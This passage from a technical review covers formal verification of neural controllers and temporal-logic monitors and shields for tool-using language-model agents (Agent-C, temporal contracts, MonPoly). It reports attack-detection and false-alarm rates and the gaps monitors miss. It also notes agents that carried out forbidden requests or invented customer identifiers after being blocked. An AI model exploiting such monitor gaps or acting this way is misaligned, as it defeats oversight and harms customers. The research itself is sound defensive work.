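In their cruise-control example, the car chooses its acceleration ten times a second and can brake or accelerate at up to 100 units. Suppose the gap is 5 and the car is closing at a speed of 25. Under full braking, it needs a distance of 25²/(2 × 100) = 3.125 to match speeds, which is less than the gap, so the invariant holds. If the network keeps the speed constant, the gap shrinks to 2.5 before the next decision, and a crash is unavoidable. The monitor's formula requires a deceleration of at least about 21.6 in this state. The verification has to show that the network satisfies the formula for every combination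 of a gap from 0 to 100 and a relative velocity from −200 to 200 that meets the invariant.

This is difficult because the formula contains squares, whereas fast tools for verifying networks accept only linear constraints. The program N³V gets around this in three steps:

1. It encloses each curve in the formula between straight line segments.
2. It divides the inputs into regions and has a standard tool check the network against the linear constraints in each.
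3. Wherever the tool finds a possible violation, it checks the original formula exactly.

The third step is feasible because the network is built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Within a small enough region, the network's output is therefore a linear function of its input, and the exact check involves only a few variables. Teuber and colleagues prove that the method finds a violation if and only if one exists.

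| Case study | Networks | Time per analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | two or four layers of 64 ReLUs | 47 to 300 seconds | the larger network was unsafe for about 3% of inputs |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | eight, each with six layers of 45 ReLUs | 0.28 to 5.45 hours | two safe, six unsafe |
| Zeppelin avoiding obstacles in wind | one | 4.1 hours | unsafe in large parts of the input space |

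The researchers retrained the larger cruise-control network twice and started about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. The retrained network was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where the car needs an emergency brake as a backup.

The aircraft networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and a separate network handles each previous advisory. In one unsafe case, the pilot has been climbing on the system's advice when the network recommends a descent instead, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two safe results assume that the other aircraft flies level. The researchers found violations for these two networks too when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. They also left out "clear of conflict", the advisory that requires no action.

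The Zeppelin example is the best argument for such proofs. Its network had completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, yet the analysis found dangerous actions across much of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind in the tests almost never produced.

Teuber and colleagues tried six general-purpose solvers on the cruise-control problem, and each timed out after 12 hours, ran out of memory or returned "unknown". A tool that simulates the network and the car together took 711 seconds to prove the car safe for a tenth of a second, from 0.009% of the starting states.

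The main limitation is network size. The largest networks in the study have 270 ReLUs, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with that number. Networks that process camera images are far larger. Retraining also requires a new analysis, although the model and its safety proof stay the same. The theorem treats the network as a function on real numbers, so the rounding problem returns when the network runs on a processor. The proof also assumes an accurate model, so the system still needs a model monitor.

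### Turning reachability results into proofs

Both a verified monitor and a verified network need a control envelope with a safety proof. For systems with many variables, KeYmaera X may be unable to complete that proof. Faster tools can calculate which states a system can reach, but they use floating-point arithmetic, and nobody has verified their code.

In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) use such a tool to find the envelope and KeYmaera X to check the result. The tool works with zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. In two dimensions, two such vectors give a parallelogram, and more vectors give a polygon with more sides.

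The proof has two parts. The first encloses the system's motion during one control period in a polynomial with an error bound. The second shows that the system obeys the safety rule throughout the period, and that the states reachable by the end of the period form a zonotope inside the original one, so a safe action is available again.

Determining whether one zonotope lies inside another is hard, but checking a suitable hint is easy. In one dimension, a zonotope is an interval. To show that the interval with centre 9 and radius 0.5 lies inside the one with centre 9.2 and radius 1, the tool supplies two numbers: the ratio of the radii, 0.5, and the distance between the centres divided by the larger radius, 0.2. Their sum is at most 1, which proves containment. In higher dimensions, the hint is a matrix and a vector. The theorem allows for small errors in them, so a fast program can calculate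 the hint with ordinary rounding.

The method is promising, but the evaluation doesn't yet demonstrate it from end to end. In both case studies, a point mass and a jet engine, Hellwig and colleagues checked that one set lay inside the other by looking at a plot. They report no running times. The point-mass model includes a disturbance that can shift the position by up to 1 cm in a 0.1-second control period. The printed error bound for that period is about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, so it covers only undisturbed motion.

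### Checking a learned certificate where the system goes

If no envelope is available, researchers can train a second network as a safety certificate, often a barrier function like those of Yüksel and colleagues. The trained function may fail to be negative in some unsafe states, or may let the system cross from positive to negative values. Checking every state for these errors can take too long.

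*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the certificate only near the states the system visits. At each step, the monitor calculates a region containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time, whatever the controller does within known limits. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor has nothing more to check. Otherwise, it finds where in the region the barrier function is zero and tests the certificate's conditions there. The function is a ReLU network, so the monitor can test one linear piece at a time. If a piece fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action.

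The test case was one satellite approaching another, with a six-dimensional state and a new command every 0.1 seconds. A conventional check of the whole state space took 50 seconds for the smallest certificate and 253 seconds for the next. For a network of eight layers with 16 units each, the check was still running after two hours. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead.

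For that eight-layer certificate, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A longer horizon gives more warning, but many of these alarms may concern states the satellite would never have reached. The proof requires every check to finish before the next observation, and an average check time of 16 milliseconds doesn't show that every check does. Henzinger and colleagues add that the fail-safe action may come too late if the system is already close to the edge of the safe region.

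Random environments need a different test. A supermartingale certificate is a function, such as the distance to a goal, whose expected value has to fall by a given amount at each step. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that moves 1 cm forward with a probability of 75% and otherwise slips back 1 cm, so it gains half a centimetre per step on average. A single slip doesn't show that the certificate is wrong, but if the robot slips half the time, the certificate is wrong because the expected distance to the goal no longer falls.

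The monitor accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, stakes part of it on a slip. With a stake of one half, a step forward multiplies its wealth by 0.875 and a slip multiplies it by 1.375. At the expected slip rate of 25%, these average to exactly 1, so its wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that its wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The monitor raises an alarm at that point, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% however long it runs. If the robot slips half the time, the monitor's wealth typically grows by about 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

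Real violations are often weaker or confined to certain states. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore also tested a monitor that sets its stakes mainly from earlier observations in similar states. On 18 variations of three control systems, it detected violations in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for a monitor that weighted all past observations equally. When a building's heating lost 12% of its power, the first monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations, while the second never raised one. Neither monitor detected a weaker fault in a system of tanks.

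Such delays may be acceptable for heating, but 732 observations at ten per second take more than a minute, which is too long for a car. The theorem limits false alarms but not missed alarms, and the monitor doesn't intervene.

### What each option costs

| Option | Work in advance | Work during operation | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified monitor code | a dL proof and a toolchain | two formulas per control cycle | any controller, as long as the model holds |
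| Proof of the network | a dL proof, then minutes to hours for each network | none for the network's actions | one small network, as long as the model holds |
| Barrier certificate checked during operation | training the certificate | a few milliseconds per step | the next few seconds, if the predicted region is right |
| Betting test of a supermartingale certificate | constructing the certificate | a small calculation per observation | the rate of false alarms |

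For a network that changes often or reads camera images, verified monitor code is the only option here that gives a lasting guarantee, because its proof doesn't depend on the network. Proving the network safe makes more sense for a small controller that stays fixed for years. The two methods can also be combined. After retraining, the cruise-control network needs a monitor only for the few states in which its proof failed.

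## Can temporal-logic monitors constrain language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions its designers provide, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". When the model writes a call, a program runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. These calls and results form a trace, so a monitor can check them against a temporal rule as it would a robot's moves, and a shield can check each call before the program runs it.

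Shields for robots need a model of the environment to guarantee that a permitted action leaves a safe way to continue. Monitors for language-model agents usually can't give this guarantee, because nobody has such a model of a company's databases, customers and business partners. A monitor for tool calls therefore enforces rules about order and permission, such as "log in before reading customer data". It can guarantee that the agent follows these rules, but not that following them prevents harm.

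Unlike a moving car, a language-model agent can usually skip an action without making matters worse, so refusing a tool call often works as the fallback action. This fails when a task is half finished. If the agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer is stranded. A safety game could rule out the cancellation in advance, but only with a model of the booking system.

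### A refund rule, call by call

Suppose an agent may issue a refund only after verifying the customer's identity. In past-time logic, the rule is

H(refund → P verified),

or "so far, every refund came after a successful identity check". The monitor stores a single value, which records whether such a check has succeeded yet. It reads this value before each call and updates it after each result.

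| Step | Proposed call | Verified so far? | Verdict | Result | Verified afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the returns policy | no | allow | text of the policy | no |
| 2 | Refund order 17 | no | block | none | no |
| 3 | Find the customer by email | no | allow | no match | no |
| 4 | Find the customer by email | no | allow | customer 52 | yes |
| 5 | Refund order 17, which belongs to customer 52 | yes | allow | refund issued | yes |
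| 6 | Refund order 20, which belongs to customer 88 | yes | allow | refund issued | yes |

Step 6 obeys the rule but is surely not what the rule's author wanted, because nobody has verified customer 88. A better rule requires every refund to a customer c to follow a verification of c. The monitor then has to store the set of verified customers. After step 4 this set contains only customer 52, so the monitor blocks step 6. If verifications expire after 30 minutes, the monitor must also store the time of each one.

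### The range of methods

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour for language-model agents, 13 of which use temporal logic. Some methods work before the agent starts, such as AgentProof, which checks the graph of an agent's workflow and found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows. AgentProof requires a workflow that designers have fixed in advance, but most agents decide what to do as they go.

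Other methods check each call as the language model proposes it. ProbGuard instead learns a Markov model from earlier runs and warns when a violation becomes likely. In one test with household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. Dantas and colleagues found no method that is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended rule and also keeps the agent useful.

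### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a shield that checks tool calls while the model is writing them. Its rule language has five basic forms. In the table, A and B are tools, and φ and ψ are conditions on the calls.

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall(A, φ) | Every call to A satisfies φ. |
| Exists(A, φ) | Some call to A satisfies φ. |
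| Before(A, φ, B, ψ) | Whenever a call to A satisfies φ, an earlier call to B satisfies ψ. |
| After(A, φ, B, ψ) | Whenever a call to A satisfies φ, a later call to B satisfies ψ. |
| Seq(A, φ, B, ψ) | The trace contains a call to A that satisfies φ, followed by a call to B that satisfies ψ. |

The conditions can compare arguments, and some forms can also refer to the results of earlier calls or query the company's database through read-only functions. Under one rule for a shop, the agent can read an order only after successfully looking up the customer who owns it.

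Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there is". The better refund rule becomes

∀t (refund at t → ∃t′ < t (verification at t′ ∧ customer at t′ = customer at t)).

Agent-C adds one fact for each past call and one for the proposed call, then uses Z3, an automated solver, to check whether the rule and the facts can all be true together. These facts don't restrict later calls, so Agent-C rejects a call only if every continuation would break the rule, as with the verdict "false" in a three-valued monitor. For example, a rule that every opened file must later be closed doesn't block opening a file. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds the fact that no more calls will follow and repeats the check. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error.

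Agent-C's solver accepts any logically possible continuation, even one the tools can't deliver. For example, if a rule requires a receipt after every payment and the email service is down, Agent-C still permits the payment because a later receipt is logically possible. Agent-C checks only traces, whereas a shield that computes a winning region permits only actions after which the agent can still guarantee compliance under the shield's model of the environment.

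### Enforcement while the model writes

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. When these probabilities are accessible, Agent-C controls the process directly:

1. The model writes a tool's name and then its arguments, in a fixed format.
2. Agent-C checks the type of each argument. If it is wrong, Agent-C erases the argument and the model tries again.
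3. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the relevant database facts and asks the solver.
4. If the solver doesn't confirm the call, Agent-C erases it and the model writes another, with a penalty on repeating the rejected one.
5. If the attempts run out, Agent-C runs no real tool and leaves an error message for the model to read at the next step.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all these probabilities, so for such models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again, which is less efficient. With the same small model on shop tasks, utility (the share of tasks completed within the rules) was 36.5% when Agent-C prompted again and 42.1% when it used the probabilities.

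The soundness theorem is the same for both. If the trace so far complies with the rules and Agent-C releases a call, the trace with that call added also complies. Every session that ends without an error is therefore compliant. The proof is short because Agent-C releases a call only after the solver has confirmed that the call complies. The theorem assumes that no other process changes the database in the meantime.

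### What 100% conformance measures

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each group, in which the simulated customer wants something the policy forbids. The agents used three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 and two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

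Conformance is the share of tasks whose finished trace satisfies the rules the researchers encoded. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% for every model on every set. The table gives the other figures for the ordinary tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
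| Shop | GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline | Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 5 of 17 cases (29%) on the adversarial shop tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so on either set.

Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to the claim that such monitors achieve 100% conformance, because the evidence comes from two studies in narrow domains. But the theorem predicts 100% conformance, so that result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The proof is better evidence of conformance in this narrow sense than any benchmark.

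An agent can follow every encoded rule and still fail its task. With Agent-C, GPT-5 broke no encoded rules on the airline tasks but completed only 43% of the tasks correctly. The other 57% may include harmless refusals as well as wrong bookings that no rule forbids.

The gains in utility are also hard to interpret. A task that the agent completes while breaking a rule scores zero, so preventing violations can raise utility even if the agent completes no more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of the shop tasks, which is more than enough to account for its gain of 4 percentage points.

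### Temporal contracts

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses LTL on finite traces and converts each rule into an automaton. Its version of the refund rule uses future-time operators and is written (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund, meaning "no refund until a policy check, or no refund at all". Because a session ends, even a rule such as "every refund leads to a confirmation" eventually gets a verdict. If a confirmation is still missing at the end, the monitor prompts the agent to send it and records a failure if the agent doesn't.

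Each contract has two parts, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, if the company's policy service supplies valid limits, the agent keeps its refunds within them. When something goes wrong, the monitor can report which part failed. The assumption only states a condition to check, so it doesn't replace a model that predicts what the environment will do.

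The contracts ran live on SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow standard procedures in seven customer-service settings. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure written in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
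| Temporal contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, the prompted agent correctly blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. The weaker agent with contracts completed fewer permitted tasks, 68% instead of 90%. These results are the best evidence so far that a temporal monitor can be strict without making an agent useless. But two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the monitor grew out of that company's software, so an independent test would be valuable.

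### Detection and false alarms on recorded runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how well general rules work on agents the rules weren't written for. They replayed recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, including AgentDojo and STAC, through the monitor MonPoly. Their five rules all require an approval before the agent takes a risky action: destroying data, switching off protection, moving money, sending information out, or changing settings or devices.

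The monitor flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC. It also flagged 36 of 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs, a false-alarm rate of 29.3%. The false-alarm rate on banking tasks was 79.2%, because those tasks normally involve moving money. On STAC, a formally verified version of the monitor and an independently built one flagged the same runs, so the errors didn't come from the monitor's code.

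The main cause was missing information. The agent in the AgentDojo runs receives one message from the user and then works alone, so none of the runs contained an approval, and the rule "no payment without approval" forbade every payment. By contrast, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations contain explicit permission from the customer before the agent changes anything. None of the recorded security benchmarks includes timestamps, so rules with time limits couldn't be tested on them.

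Rules that use the available history did better. One flags a payment only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's records. On banking runs, replacing the general payment rule with this one cut false alarms from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary runs, though a larger sample from many models confirmed that the change reduces false alarms.

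Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs. Across 22 models, their contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The general rules had about the same detection rate but far more false alarms. However, the contracts used the benchmark's reference solution for each task to identify legitimate recipients, and a real company has no such reference. Both studies replayed finished runs, so neither shows what an agent would have done after the monitor blocked a call.

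### From text to logical facts

The formulas contain facts such as "verified" and "approved", and a program has to decide when these are true. On a robot, sensor error can make these decisions wrong. Tool calls can be much easier to judge, because each call has an exact name and exact arguments. When Xiao and colleagues gave the monitor perfect information about the most influential fact on SOPBench, detection rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%, so almost all the misses came from gaps in the rules.

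Sorting tools into general classes is less reliable. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keyword, and the results matched a person's for 47 of 54 tool names. In an early version, the keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", also matched tools for the messaging service Slack, so the monitor treated them as approvals. Across four ways of assigning the classes, the false-alarm rate on AgentDojo ranged from 26% to 44%.

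Free conversation is even harder to monitor. When Kekatos and colleagues searched the STAC conversations for signs of permission, a loose keyword search found them in 14.5% of the attacks and a strict one in 8.1%. Agent-C avoids such searches by adding a tool that records the customer's approval. But the agent calls this tool, so the record depends on how the language model interprets a reply like "fine, I suppose". If the model misinterprets the reply, the trace contains a false approval but still conforms to the specification. An approval button that only the customer can press would remove this weakness.

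The history can also contain false information from outside sources, so Kekatos and colleagues recommend trusting a recorded fact only if the agent looked it up itself.

### Rules written by language models

Writing rules takes an expert, so researchers have language models translate policies into logic. The resulting formula can be well formed but mean something different from the policy. For example, "refund only after verification" might become "after every verification, issue a refund". Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90% of translations into temporal logic were well formed, but they found no study of open-ended tasks in which fewer than 10% of translations had the wrong meaning. In a related test with a planning language, only 24.8% of GPT-4o's translations had the right meaning. Newer models may do much better, but a monitor would still strictly enforce any rule they mistranslated.

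People make such mistakes too. Kamath and colleagues warn that joining two "Before" rules can require more than the person writing them intended. For example, someone who wants a login and then a confirmation before each refund might write "confirmation before refund" and "login before confirmation". These rules also require a login before confirmations that have nothing to do with refunds.

In one approach, Xiao and colleagues have a model draft formulas from a fixed set of facts, translate each formula back into ordinary language, and ask people to review it. Software then checks for rules that contradict one another, but it can't detect a consistent rule with the wrong meaning. The researchers leave fully automatic translation to future work.

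Kamath and colleagues offer some evidence that models can already write rules from a policy document well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the shop's rules from its policy document, and a small agent that followed them had the same conformance and utility as with the handwritten rules. The model's version contained some unnecessary checks, but they did no measurable damage. This result comes from one clear policy in a setting designed for testing, so it is weak evidence of how well models would handle vague or conflicting policies.

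### Harms that no rule mentions

In STAC, 136 of the 483 attacks ended with an action outside the five general classes, so none of the rules applied to it. Other harms, such as dangerous advice in the agent's reply, don't involve a tool call. Of the successful AgentDojo attacks that the contracts missed, 82% involved no harmful call.

More specific rules can help. The benchmark R-Judge contains 301 unsafe and 270 safe records of agent behaviour. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues argue that most of the unsafe cases depend on the meaning of the text, which rules about the structure of a trace can't capture. Xiao and colleagues' contracts detected 87% of the unsafe records, and the reported precision implies that they also flagged about 3% of the safe ones. However, Xiao and colleagues derived the contracts from R-Judge's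 own list of risks, so the result may not carry over to unlisted risks. Both groups conclude that a temporal monitor needs a separate check of what the text means.

Rules can also forbid behaviour that does little harm. The policies in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in at least 97% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful. The share of tasks that it completed without a violation in all four attempts was 0% under the full set of rules and 19% to 59%, depending on the setting, when this rule was left out.

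### What happens after a block

Blocking an agent's forbidden actions doesn't ensure that it completes its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a safeguard stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions by two open-weight models, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, they often invented customer identifiers and tried again until the task got stuck. The survey calls this loss in task completion the "verifier tax" and rates the evidence for it as very uncertain because nobody has repeated the study.

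Agent-C and the temporal contracts are both designed to avoid this by helping the agent find a permitted action. Agent-C makes the model write another call immediately, while the contracts return a message such as "call check_policy first". Their results suggest that a large loss isn't inevitable, although differences in models, rules and measures make the studies hard to compare. On SOPBench's healthcare tasks, however, the contracts lowered the completion rate from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the message, even though it was allowed to.
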